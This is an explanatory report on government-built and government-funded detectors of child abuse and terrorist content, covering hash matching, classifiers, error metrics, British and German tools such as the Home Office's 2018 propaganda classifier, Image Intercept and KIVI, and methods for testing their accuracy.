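# Government-built detectors of illegal content: error rates, resistance to manipulation and accountability

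## How the detectors work and where the state comes in

State-built detectors are software tools that search online platforms for illegal content. A public authority builds, commissions or funds them, or requires platforms to use them. Most look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes images, video and other records, or for terrorist content such as propaganda and recruitment posts. Platforms receive too many uploads for people to check each one, so software makes the first selection, and its mistakes reach moderators and sometimes the police.

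Detectors rely mainly on two techniques. Hash matching finds copies of material that someone has already reviewed and listed, while classifiers estimate whether an unreviewed file belongs to an illegal category.

### Hash matching

A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file to serve as its fingerprint. When analysts confirm that a picture is illegal, they add its hash to a hash list. A platform then computes the hash of each upload and checks it against the list, so it doesn't have to hold the illegal pictures itself.

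Exact (cryptographic) hashing gives matching results only for identical files. If someone uploads a listed picture unchanged, the hashes match and the platform can be practically certain that it is the same picture. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so the detector misses a copy that a phone has compressed.

A perceptual hash changes little when the picture changes slightly. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example. The program turns a picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a grid of five by five squares, and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. Ofcom's sample picture yields 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. If the hash of a resaved copy differs in two of those 25 digits, the distance between the hashes is 2/25, or 0.08, and a detector that accepts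 any distance up to a threshold of 0.1 reports a match. A detector with a hash function H, a hash list D, a distance d and a threshold ε flags an item m when some hash h′ in D satisfies d(H(m), h′) ≤ ε. Working systems, such as PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009 and which is one of the oldest, use longer hashes and more sophisticated calculations, but their rule has the same form.

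The method compares whole pictures without identifying what they show. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. Unrelated images sometimes share a hash by chance, which engineers call a collision.

Detection then depends on the list of hashes. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has shared more than nine million hashes with technology providers and partner organisations, according to *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026). The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain keeps another list, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, runs one for terrorist content. Ofcom warns that a list may be incomplete or contain wrong entries, and that outsiders can hardly check it because possessing the pictures behind the hashes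 may be a crime. If the list's keeper has not retained the original pictures, it may be impossible to verify a match.

### Classifiers for new images and for text

A classifier is a model that developers train on labelled examples to score new files. Suppose an image that is on no list scores 0.94 for CSAM, and a family's beach photograph scores 0.35. With a threshold of 0.8, the software flags only the first. Text classifiers work the same way. A post inviting readers to join an armed group and write for directions might score 0.91 for terrorist recruitment. A newspaper article quoting the post might score 0.88 because it contains most of the same telling words, so the software would flag both at the same threshold. Keyword lists are cruder than text classifiers because they match only the words.

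A classifier learns whatever patterns predict the label in its training data, and these may not be the features that matter in law. Wilde describes research classifiers at ZAC NRW, the central cybercrime prosecution unit of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, that flagged flowers and babies in nappies.

Wilde, a researcher at the Charité hospital in Berlin, distinguishes sharply between the two techniques. Matching is a lookup, so testers can check its results against known answers. Material nobody has seen has no known answers, so Wilde argues that nobody can establish the error rate in advance, even in principle. This is slightly overstated, because a tester can hold back some reviewed images from the training data and measure how the classifier scores them, which gives an error rate for material that is new to the software. But the tester cannot know whether next year's illegal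 material will resemble those images, and offenders have every reason to make it different.

### From scan to enforcement

When a user posts a picture on a social network in Britain, the platform's software computes its hash and compares it with the list. The software can miss a listed picture that someone has altered beyond recognition, or flag a lawful one that resembles a listed picture. Even when it matches perfectly, it can flag a lawful picture if the list contains a wrong entry.

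The flag then normally goes to a human moderator. For its consultation *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024), the regulator Ofcom sent formal questions to ten companies that make detectors. It found that most detectors are part of layered systems, in which several tools feed one another and people check the output. (CSEA, child sexual exploitation and abuse, is the British legal category that includes CSAM and offences such as grooming.) Some of the companies regarded the software as a substitute for moderators, others as a way of sorting their queue. According to Ofcom's draft guidance on matching intimate images, the right amount of review depends on how the matching is set up and whether anyone has verified the hashes. Moderators also make errors, by approving a wrong flag or dismissing a right one.

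If the moderator agrees, the platform removes the picture. Section 66 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 separately requires platforms to report CSEA content to the National Crime Agency. The Act contains no equivalent duty for other illegal content, including terrorist content.

The report names an account, and police have to find out who was using it. This step can introduce errors that the detector did not cause. In 2024, Wilde reports, ZAC NRW declined to open around 2,300 investigations after concluding that the people referred to it had done nothing wrong. Someone had hijacked their social media accounts to post abuse material. The flags were correct, since the material was real, so no test of the software would have counted them as mistakes. A prosecutor still had to read each one before dropping it.

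### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector scans 100 items, of which five are illegal, with this result:

| | Illegal in fact | Lawful in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 1 (false negative) | 91 (true negatives) |

Regulators and developers calculate all their measures from these four cells. The definitions here match the glossary in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026).

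- A false positive is a lawful item that the detector flags, and a false negative is an illegal item that it misses.
- The false positive rate is the share of lawful items that the detector wrongly flags: 4 of 95, or 4.2%.
- Recall is the share of illegal items that the detector finds: 4 of 5, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact illegal: 4 of 8, or 50%.
- Prevalence is the share of all scanned items that are illegal: 5 of 100, or 5%.

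People often confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a given flag is wrong. In the table, the false positive rate is 4.2%, but 50% of flags are wrong. The gap widens as prevalence falls, and prevalence on a real platform is far below 5%.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here. It is the share of all items that the detector sorts correctly, which in the table is 95%. A detector that never flags anything would also reach 95%, since 95 of the 100 items are lawful. In its 2024 consultation, Ofcom used the same mix of five illegal and 95 lawful items to show that a detector that finds every illegal item but raises ten false alarms has an accuracy of only 90%, and so looks worse than one that flags nothing.

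### Moving the threshold

Whoever runs a detector can make it stricter by raising a classifier's score threshold or reducing the distance permitted between perceptual hashes, and looser by doing the opposite. In the table below, the middle row repeats the table above, the loose row is Ofcom's example, and the strict row adds an invented setting for the same 100 items.

| Setting | Illegal items found (of 5) | Lawful items flagged (of 95) | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
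|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 1 | 60% | 75% | 1.1% |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 80% | 50% | 4.2% |
| Loose | 5 | 10 | 100% | 33% | 10.5% |

With each step down the table, the detector finds one more illegal item and flags more lawful ones. A better detector can improve on every row, but if a detector's scores for lawful and illegal items overlap, changing its threshold only trades one error for the other. Developers plot recall against false positive rate as a curve covering every threshold. A single figure from that curve means little unless the developer also states the threshold.

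The best point on the curve depends on what happens to the flagged content. Companies told Ofcom that they favour precision when they act directly on the output, and recall when moderators will check it. ZAC NRW's classifiers are an extreme case of favouring recall. The unit tested them on files that police had already seized under reasonable suspicion, where missing illegal content is worse than flagging lawful content, and accepted false positive rates of 5 to 7%. At those rates, an investigator has to look at some extra files on one suspect's hard disk. If the same setting were used on a whole population's messages, it would flag one in every 14 to 20 lawful pictures.

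### Why terrorist content is harder to define

All of these measures assume that somebody can tell which items are illegal. For CSAM, reviewers can mostly tell from the picture itself, because the law forbids the image whoever holds it. Some cases are hard, such as judging the apparent age of an older teenager, and countries draw the line in somewhat different places, but two trained reviewers will usually agree.

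Terrorism has no universally accepted definition, and existing definitions depend on purpose. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 requires the action to be meant to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause and, in most cases, also to be designed to influence a government or intimidate the public. A picture of a rifle does not show either purpose. The same execution video can be propaganda on one account, news on another and evidence in a human rights archive. A hash match shows that two files are alike, but not whether the second person is using the file as the first one did. This is why, in the answers Ofcom collected, detectors for terrorist content often worked together with human review.

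It also makes the error rates disputable. If two reviewers label the archive's video differently, the detector's false positive rate depends on whose label is used. Respondents to the consultation raised concerns about the shortage of standard definitions and hash lists for terrorist content, and about the risk of deleting too much. Ofcom agreed in 2026 that such content can need nuanced judgement about context, but it kept one set of general standards for both categories. Grooming is also hard to classify, since a message to a child may be innocent or criminal depending on who sends it and why.

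### Four roles of the state

An authority that builds a detector, or pays for one, is responsible for the training data, the threshold and the published test results, and there may be nobody else who can correct them. The authority may also run the detector itself. Negotiators on the EU's planned regulation on child sexual abuse have largely agreed that a new EU Centre may search publicly accessible content for known and new material, according to Rudl (2026), *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*.

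Supplying the hash list is less visible than building the detector but can matter as much, because the platform's software then applies the supplier's judgement of what is illegal. Private organisations run most of the lists that platforms use today. British police keep a database of abuse images they find, which held 2.1 million unique images in the year to March 2019. The European Parliament wants services that search voluntarily to connect to the EU Centre's database and look only for material in it. A wrong entry there would produce the same false match on every connected service.

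Accreditation is a formal finding that a private company's tool meets published minimum standards. Britain published its standards on 4 September 2026 in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). Ofcom will accredit individual products, although Cyacomb, which makes such tools, had suggested that the law might allow approval of hash matching in general. Accreditation does not establish whether a product suits a particular service.

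Ordering is the strongest of the four. Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can serve a Technology Notice that requires a service to use accredited technology, or to make its best efforts to develop or source some. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* records that Ofcom had served none by February 2026, when the accreditation standards did not yet exist. Ofcom's Codes of Practice already recommend hash matching for known CSAM in public posts on certain services, but a provider may choose another measure if it records how that measure meets its duties, and the Codes may not recommend scanning private messages. A notice removes that choice and, for CSEA, can cover private messages.

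Permitting scanning is a separate role for the state. EU law lets messaging services scan voluntarily until 2028, but exempts apps with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read messages, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan voluntarily, according to the German journalist Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would add compulsory detection orders. The member states' governments want to delete those orders and make voluntary scanning permanent, while Parliament wants to keep the orders but target them narrowly. On 2 December 2026, six days before the talks were due to close, the main points were still unresolved.

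### When the state acts on an error

A platform that removes a lawful picture wrongs its user, who loses a post or perhaps an account. British law requires the platform to have only reasonable grounds to infer that the content is illegal. Ofcom notes that this is not a criminal threshold and has no criminal implications for the user. Police need more than a platform's inference to search a home, seize devices or bring a case to court, and they need separate powers under the investigatory powers legislation to intercept someone's communications.

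The reporting duty requires platforms to pass flags to the police. A company may reasonably choose a loose threshold when its own moderators will check the flags. If the same flags go to a police unit, the people flagged face consequences for which nobody chose that threshold. A government order adds to the problem because a user whom one platform treats badly can normally switch to another, but switching doesn't help when the order makes many services use the same list.

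Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, objects even to the voluntary version. He argues that suspicionless mass surveillance does not become lawful because companies do it voluntarily, and he would allow detection in private messages only on concrete suspicion, by court order, against named suspects and for known material. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, fears that searching only individual users would reduce the amount of abuse material found. This is a serious worry, because a missed image can mean that a child's abuse continues. But more flags do not necessarily protect more children. The thirteen ZAC NRW prosecutors who do this work completed about 11,600 investigations against identified suspects and 3,200 against unidentified ones in 2025. They already work at capacity, so each mistaken referral takes time away from such cases.

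## Detectors that governments have built and what they have published

Police and prosecutors need to know how many false alarms to expect from a detector, and the authority that built it is best placed to measure this. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published a false alarm figure in 2018 for a tool that finds Islamic State videos. For its tools against child abuse images, and for the search tool that Germany's media authorities share, the public figures cover speed, cost and volume rather than false alarms. Other governments also build detectors, so Britain and Germany are only a sample.

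### The 2018 tool for Islamic State videos

ASI Data Science, a private company now called Faculty, used £600,000 of government money to build a classifier that scores a video's pictures and sound. The company trained it on more than 1,000 Islamic State videos. The Home Office announced it on 13 February 2018 in *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*. The ministry wanted smaller platforms to build it into their upload process, because large companies had their own software and Islamic State supporters were moving away from them. Those supporters had used more than 400 platforms in 2017.

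The ministry said tests had shown that the tool could "automatically detect 94% of Daesh propaganda with 99.995% accuracy". It said that if the tool analysed a million randomly selected videos, "only 50 would require additional human review".

The 94% is recall. Faculty's later account, techUK's *Stopping the spread of online Daesh propaganda* (2022), calls the second figure, 99.995%, the true negative rate. This is the share of other videos that the tool correctly leaves alone, not accuracy in the usual sense. The false positive rate is therefore 0.005%, or one in 20,000 of those videos.

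The ministry did not say how many videos the developers had tested, who labelled them or what threshold they used. The number of videos matters a great deal when the rate is this low, because a test on 2,000 lawful videos would most likely produce no false alarms whether the true rate was one in 20,000 or one in 10,000.

John Gibson of ASI gave some of the missing detail when journalists asked for it. He told Channel 4 News, in *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*, that the developers had deliberately concentrated on official or quasi-official releases from Islamic State's media agencies. They may not have included supporters' home-made videos, so the 94% probably applies to a narrower class of material than "Daesh propaganda" suggests.

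The false positive rate came from a random sample of videos, most of which hardly anyone would mistake for propaganda. Difficult cases, such as footage of the war in Syria, are a tiny part of such a sample. If a million videos included 1,000 war clips and all 50 false positives were among those clips, the overall rate would still be 0.005%, but the tool would have wrongly flagged 5% of the war clips. Gibson said ASI had also tested the tool on examples chosen to trick it and had trained it hard to avoid this kind of error. When asked whether it flagged Syrian footage more often, he said he did not know.

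Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative website Bellingcat, had reason to ask because YouTube's software had deleted his research videos the year before. He thought their soundtracks and black flags were probably the cause. Because that was different software, his case shows what kind of mistake to expect from the Home Office tool but not how often the tool would make it.

The claim about human review was wrong, as the Home Office and ASI admitted to Channel 4. The 50 videos are only the false alarms, and moderators have to check everything the tool flags to find them. Channel 4 calculated that if the million videos included 100 from Islamic State, moderators would have 150 to check. At 94% recall, they would have 144.

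The mistake persisted. The government's National Security Capability Review used the original wording, as Middle East Eye reported. In 2022 Faculty wrote that a platform with five million uploads a day would have to review only around 250, which again leaves out the real propaganda. Nawaz's academic comment on the tool, in *Online Extremism*, made a different mistake by counting false alarms within a sample of Islamic State videos, where there can be none.

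No outsider could test the tool. The BBC's reporters were briefed on how it worked but had to agree not to share the precise method, according to medConfidential's *Home Office's ISIS AI project* (2018). The ministry offered the method only to smaller companies. The secrecy was meant to stop terrorists from working out how to get past the software, which is a fair reason to withhold the features a classifier relies on but a much weaker reason to withhold the size of a test set.

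medConfidential, a privacy campaign group, also went through the government's own ethical framework for data science and answered each question with official statements about the tool. For the steps taken to make the model accurate, it could enter only the figures from the press release. For who had signed the project off, it entered the words that introduced Rudd's quote.

The tool did not become the upload filter that the ministry had described. Faculty reported in 2022 that the major video platforms had all built their own models, and that its tool's main user had been law enforcement, which used it to find and analyse terrorist material online. Faculty had also extended the tool to al-Qaeda propaganda and to audio, images and text. The company repeated the 2018 figures in that account but gave none for the extended version.

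### Police tools for seized devices

The Home Office has spent much more on tools for examining suspects' devices. They depend on the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), which holds the abuse images and videos that British police forces and the National Crime Agency have found. It went live in December 2014. The Home Office developed it with the police and industry, and police chiefs are responsible for the data, according to the department's *Child abuse image database (CAID)*. By 2019 it contained 13 million images, presumably including many copies, since the count of unique images was 2.1 million.

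When officers seize a drive, software compares its files with the database and picks out the images that police have already graded, so officers need not grade them again. One force told the ministry that a case with 10,000 images used to take up to three days and now takes an hour. The Judiciary of England and Wales told courts in its *Better Case Management Newsletter* (2016) that the database would change how officers investigate low-level offenders.

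The Home Office's *Pioneering new tools to be rolled out in fight against child abusers* describes three tools that the ministry added in 2019 at a cost of £1.76 million. It developed them with three British companies, Qumodo, Vigil AI and Cyan Forensics. One tool matches files faster, cutting the time for a one-terabyte drive from up to 24 hours to 30 minutes. Another finds images that show the same scene, to help identify victims. The third is a classifier that sorts images by severity, from grade C up to grade A. The ministry reported that the trials were successful but gave no error rate for any of the tools.

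Error rates matter most for the grading classifier, because it also grades images that nobody has reviewed. It can label a lawful picture as abuse, but it can also put a grade B image in grade A, and grades affect sentencing. A single false positive rate would not show the second kind of mistake. A useful test report would show, for each true grade, how many images the classifier put in every other grade.

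In 2019 the ministry's safeguard was that officers would still look at the images. Officers had been grading up to 200 images an hour, and the ministry expected the classifier to raise this to as many as 2,000. At that rate an officer has less than two seconds per image, which is enough to spot a holiday photograph flagged by mistake but perhaps not to correct a borderline grade. The ministry was also discussing with senior judges how prosecutors might use machine grading in court.

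O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *Met to use AI for faster identification of child sexual abuse victims* that the Metropolitan Police was looking at AI that would grade and prioritise images without officers having to review them by hand. This would spare officers distressing work and might help police reach some children sooner. It would also remove the manual review that made the lack of a published accuracy figure tolerable.

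Accuracy figures may well exist. The Home Office's *Online child sexual abuse and exploitation (OCSAE) Innovation Lab privacy notice* describes a police-run lab, hosted by the Metropolitan Police, where suppliers' proposals go forward for evaluation. That is a check by the customer, which is better than none. Roke's *Vigil AI datasheet* (2025), a sales document for one of the 2019 suppliers' products, gives a speed of up to 1.44 million images an hour, but its entry for classifier accuracy reads "Please contact for details." A police force can presumably get those details, but a defence lawyer may find it harder.

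The newest use of the database is at the border. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) sets out a new power for Border Force officers to make travellers unlock a phone or laptop on reasonable suspicion that it holds CSAM. A scan then takes about 15 seconds and looks only for files in the database, so it will miss images that an offender has made but police have never seen. If the scan finds a match, the officer gets an alert but doesn't see the picture. This protects officers and the traveller's privacy, but also means that nobody at the desk can recognise a wrong match.

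The ministry asked travellers to agree to a trial of the scan, and more than 80% did. Of the 44 devices examined, 70% yielded "actionable intelligence", a third of it relevant to child protection. These results are promising but don't measure accuracy. The ministry did not publish how many devices produced a match, how many matches were wrong or how it chose the travellers. The sample also excludes everyone who refused, perhaps including the people most likely to be carrying illegal material.

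Even a well-measured error rate from seized devices would not hold on a platform. Illegal files are far more prevalent on a suspect's drive than among a platform's uploads, so precision will be higher on the drive. The lawful files also differ. Vigil AI's software has a separate category for legal adult pornography, which investigators can expect to find on a suspect's computer, while a social network receives millions of pictures of children on beaches and in baths. A classifier that rarely confuses adult pornography with abuse may still mistake family photos for abuse, so the false positive rate can change as well as precision. Exact hash matching is the exception, because identical files match wherever they are found.

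### Image Intercept and other tools for platforms

Hashes of images from the police database also reach platforms through the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). The charity says it is the only body outside law enforcement with access to CAID. Since 2020 the Home Office and Thorn, an American child protection organisation, have paid for an IWF team to assess the images and compute their hashes. By the end of 2024 the team had 11 graders and five quality checkers. An analyst judges every image against British sentencing guidelines before the IWF sends out its hash, so an officer's mistake in the police database does not pass straight to companies.

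Access to the police database also helps with victims aged 16 and 17, whom moderators often take for adults. If police have identified the child, the analysts can look up the exact age. Because the charity keeps the images, it can recheck a disputed entry.

Image Intercept makes this list available to small platforms for free. The Home Office funded the tool and the charity runs it, according to the IWF's *Teens face 'crisis' of online sexual exploitation* (2025), which announced it on 23 April 2025. A website adds a short piece of code, and the tool checks each upload against the list, which held 2,883,015 hashes at the time. It uses exact hashing, PhotoDNA and a method from the company Videntifier, according to the IWF's *Image Intercept*. During 2025 it checked 12,607,541 images and videos and found 16,339 confirmed matches, or about one in 770.

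The charity presents these numbers as evidence that the tool is effective, and they do show that it finds a lot of abuse material on sites that previously had no practical way to look for it. The false positive rate was at most about 0.13%, which is what it would be if every match were wrong, and it was almost certainly lower. Precision can't be calculated because the charity does not explain what made a match "confirmed" or whether a person looked at the uploaded file. Recall can't be calculated either, because nobody counted the listed pictures that got through in altered form. An error rate would be easier to interpret if the charity also separated exact matches from perceptual ones.

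Blocking abuse imagery is close to solved only for unaltered copies of listed pictures, although the charity's chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, called it "technically a solved problem".

Under Theresa May's government, the Home Office also put £600,000 into Project Arachnid, a Canadian charity's software for finding abuse images on websites, forums and chat services. It also held a hackathon with Microsoft, where engineers from several large companies made a prototype for flagging conversations in which an adult may be grooming a child. The hackathon lasted two days, which left little time for testing. The Home Office promised in *New tool developed to tackle online child grooming* that other companies would get the tool free once it was complete.

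More recently, the government has worked on testing detectors. In September 2025 an MP asked what assessment the Home Office had made of AI detection in preventing online child sexual abuse. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Jess Phillips replied by describing the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which the ministry had led with the Alan Turing Institute and others. Its results included a tool for evaluating detectors scientifically. The ministry's earlier tools lacked a shared test of this kind, although deepfake detection covers only part of the problem, since real photographs of abuse are not deepfakes.

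### KIVI, the German media authorities' search tool

German media regulators use a tool called KIVI to search public websites and social networks for illegal posts. The regulator in North Rhine-Westphalia commissioned a feasibility study in 2019, and the Berlin company Condat began building the software the next year, according to the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW's *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech*. All 14 German media authorities now use KIVI, which scans more than 10,000 pages a day. It is unrelated to ZAC NRW's classifiers, although both come from North Rhine-Westphalia.

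KIVI searches for hate speech, depictions of violence, pornography and other content that may harm minors. Much of this is harder to define than CSAM, and some of it is legal for adults. It starts from keywords and links, follows the links on any suspicious page it finds, and analyses images and videos. Staff then decide whether each result breaks media law, and a legal team takes up the confirmed cases.

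The regulators have published no error rate. Jan Thomsen of Condat gave a talk that covered detection rates for different kinds of violation, but the published summary of it, by Thomsen, in *Fighting unlawful content on the internet with AI-based monitoring*, has no figures. The keyword lists are secret too. The regulator for Berlin and Brandenburg explained that website owners could otherwise adapt their wording to avoid them, in a reply published in the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Telemedienaufsicht* (2026). (The Abgeordnetenhaus is Berlin's state parliament.)

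The same parliamentary question asked how many of KIVI's finds were confirmed by staff each year, and in which legal categories. The regulator, which had assessed the data protection risks in its own audit, replied that it keeps no such breakdown and no such statistics on the cases it passed to prosecutors. But staff in North Rhine-Westphalia record every confirmed suspicion in the tool and return the unconfirmed ones to it so that it can learn from them. The regulators could therefore calculate KIVI's precision from records they already make. They couldn't calculate its recall, because nobody reviews the pages that KIVI did not flag.

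The published figures are incomplete. In Thuringia, the media authority sent 20 cases directly to the chief public prosecutor's office between 2022 and 2024, and KIVI had found 16 of them, according to the Thüringer Landtag's *„Künstliche Intelligenz vigilare“ (KIVI)* (2026). The state government did not report their outcomes. Nationwide, KIVI had found about 130,840 potential violations, according to a press figure quoted in Wagner's *Landesmedienanstalten durchsuchen Internet mit KI-Tool und leiten Ergebnisse an den Verfassungsschutz weiter* (2026). Wagner, a state deputy for the right-wing opposition party AfD, asked how many had proved unfounded. The question deserves an answer whatever one thinks of the party, because the total does not show how many of the suspected violations were real.

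KIVI is harder to test because it keeps learning from its users' daily feedback. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Effective media supervision on the net* describes this feedback as the way KIVI improves, and it may well work. But it also means the tool changes somewhat within a year, and the regulators have also improved its handling of Arabic and English, so an error rate from 2022 would be out of date by now.

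The German states plan to require testing by law. The Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026) contains the draft treaty that their heads of government approved on 25 June 2026. Regulators would have to validate such tools before using them and regularly afterwards, publish the main results every year, and tell a provider when a tool played a part in a case against it. A person would have to promptly check each item a tool flagged, and the regulator would have to delete the personal data if nobody had done so after 30 days. The states intend the treaty to take effect on 1 August 2027.

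This would be a real improvement, since the tool has run for years under the regulators' general powers. But the draft does not specify an accuracy measure or require an outside tester, and it leaves the details to rules that the regulators will write themselves.

### Claims and evidence compared

| Detector | Used on | Published claim | Published method | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
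| Home Office and ASI tool, 2018 | Intended for platforms; mainly used by police | 94% recall; false positive rate of 0.005% | Over 1,000 training videos; random sample of unknown size | None known; journalists' questions led to one correction |
| CAID fast matching, 2019 | Seized devices | One terabyte in 30 minutes | Comparison with known images; no error test published | None known; police evaluate suppliers' tools |
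| CAID grading classifier, 2019 | Seized devices | Up to 2,000 images graded an hour | Officers review the output; no error test published | None known; police evaluate suppliers' tools |
| Border device scan, 2026 | Travellers' devices | 70% of 44 devices yielded intelligence | Trial with consenting travellers; number of matches not published | None known |
| Image Intercept, 2025 | Small platforms | 16,339 confirmed matches in 12.6 million files | Names of the hashing technologies; process for vetting the list | None known |
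| KIVI, in development since 2020 | Public websites and social networks | More than 10,000 pages scanned a day | General description; keyword lists secret | None known; draft treaty would require validation |

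## Measuring error rates before a detector is used

None of the six tools in the table came with a test that an outsider could repeat. In such a test, testers collect items that experts have already judged, run the detector over them and count its mistakes. They have to make several decisions first, and a careless one can change the result more than switching to a better detector would. Ofcom worked through many of these decisions in the annexes to its 2024 consultation. In May 2026 it chose not to require independent tests for now, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

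### Deciding what counts as illegal

Testers first write down which law the detector helps enforce and which items that law covers. Even a category like "Islamic State propaganda" can be unclear. Channel 4 News pointed to Kateeba al-Kawthar, an armed group that the British government describes as aligned with the most extreme groups in Syria and lists as a separate organisation. If a detector for Islamic State videos flags one of that group's videos, the testers could count it as a false positive, because it comes from a different organisation, or as a true positive, because it is still propaganda for a banned group. Either choice is defensible if they make it before they know which one improves the score.

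A definition also has to produce the same answer when different people apply it. *Blurred Boundaries* (van Ginkel, Mehra and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Dutch government, tested this for terrorist and borderline content. The researchers turned the EU's definition of terrorist content and parts of the Dutch criminal code into a checklist, and added a category for "implicit extremist content", which covers posts that hide a hateful or violent message behind irony, code or allusion. They then scored 320 posts from Instagram, TikTok and Reddit. They judged 13 to be hate speech, incitement to violence or both, and found no terrorist content, probably because the platforms had already removed it.

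A second researcher scored 34 of the posts again, and the verdict changed for 19 of them. Eleven posts that had passed as lawful became implicit extremist content, four went the other way, and four moved between the illegal and implicit categories. That share overstates ordinary disagreement, because the team had picked 26 of the 34 as hard cases. Most of the verdicts on the other eight posts, which were chosen at random, matched, but eight posts are too few to estimate a rate of disagreement. Detectors make most of their mistakes on hard cases, so testers need reliable labels most for those posts.

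The researchers disagreed most about questions they could not answer from the post alone. They gave different answers for 31 of the 34 posts on whether the author knew that the audience might be capable of a terrorist act, probably in part because the first researcher had read every post from an account and the second saw only one. The results also depended heavily on the rule for combining the answers. If a single warning sign was enough, 195 of the 320 posts counted as implicit extremist content, but only 61 did if the post had to conceal its meaning and show one other sign.

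Van Ginkel and colleagues concluded that a universal and fully reliable framework is not currently feasible. Their sample contained no overt terrorist propaganda, so it doesn't show how often experts would disagree about an execution video with a group's logo on it. It also contained no CSAM, which leaves reviewers much less to interpret.

### Labelling the test items

To test a detector of terrorist content, at least two reviewers should label each item without seeing each other's answers. A third should settle disagreements, and the testers should publish how often the reviewers disagreed. The testers can also show how much the disagreements affect measured precision. If a detector flags 1,000 posts, and the reviewers agree that 600 are illegal and 250 are lawful but split over the other 150, its precision is between 60% and 75%, depending on how many of the disputed posts are illegal.

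Rare labelling mistakes also matter when a detector's error rate is tiny. If reviewers have overlooked one illegal item in every 10,000 that they labelled lawful, a perfect detector will flag all of those items, and its measured false positive rate will be 0.01%, twice the rate the Home Office claimed for its 2018 tool. Reviewers should therefore recheck every item where the detector and the label disagree. They should also recheck a sample where the two agree, because otherwise every correction will be in the detector's favour.

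### Getting test data lawfully

Recall can only be measured on illegal items, and most people commit a crime if they possess CSAM. Ofcom expected to need special agreements with police forces to obtain it, and thought it could get other data from public collections, contractors and companies.

The false positive rate is easier to measure because the test needs only lawful items. Apple (2021) measured it for a hash-matching system meant to check photographs that users uploaded to iCloud, a plan it later dropped. Apple, which had no abuse images, computed the hashes of 100 million lawful photographs and compared them with hashes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. An outside tester with access to the software and the list could do the same without possessing an illegal picture, but outsiders rarely get that access. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* points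 out that independent evaluations have used substitute data because researchers cannot reach the operational database.

Test data also has to be new to the detector. A classifier tested on pictures from its training data will score too well. Ofcom worried that this could happen with indecent images of children, because there may be few separate collections. It proposed a further test on data collected after the developer submits the product. Ofcom also planned to remove duplicates. Otherwise, one easy picture that appears 500 times would count as 500 successes.

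### Choosing the mix and the threshold

On most services nearly every item is lawful, so a test set with the same proportions would need millions of items to include a handful of illegal ones. Ofcom therefore proposed test sets with a larger share of illegal material than a platform would carry. It also wanted extra "near-neighbours", lawful items that resemble illegal ones, such as adult pornography in a test for CSAM or religious content in a test for some terrorist material.

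A test set can sensibly contain a larger share of illegal items than the platform does, but some of the results then no longer apply to the platform. Ofcom listed ten measures of a detector's performance. Two concern speed, and four (recall, the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the true negative rate) stay the same whatever share of the test set is illegal. The other four, accuracy, precision, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient, change with that share. For example, a detector with 94% recall and a false positive rate of 0.005% has a precision above 99.99% if half the test items are illegal, but a lower precision on a platform where illegal items are rarer.

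Extra near-neighbours also raise the measured false positive rate, and testers have to correct for this. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 20 of a million ordinary photographs and 50 of 10,000 near-neighbours. Together, that is 70 errors in 1,010,000 images, or 0.0069%. But if near-neighbours make up one in a thousand lawful uploads on the platform, the expected rate there is 0.0025%. The testers should publish that figure, which can be used to predict the moderators' workload. They should also publish the 0.5% rate for near-neighbours, which matters to users such as a swimming club that posts pictures of its junior team.

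Testers also need to fix the threshold before the test. Steinebach (2024) could find no official threshold for PhotoDNA in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*. He resaved 2,000 photographs as compressed files and checked whether the software still recognised them. It recognised 48% of the copies when he allowed a distance of 50 between two hashes, and 91% when he allowed 100. If testers try many thresholds on the test data and report the best one, the result partly reflects luck. They can avoid this by tuning the detector on separate data and publishing the threshold before they open the test set.

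### Reporting the result

The testers should run the same version that the platform will use, and count its flags before moderators correct them. They should report each rate with a confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result. If a detector finds 940 of 1,000 illegal videos, its recall is 94%, with a 95% interval from about 92% to 95%. If only 50 of those videos are in Arabic and it finds 47, recall for Arabic is also 94%, but the interval runs from 84% to 98%.

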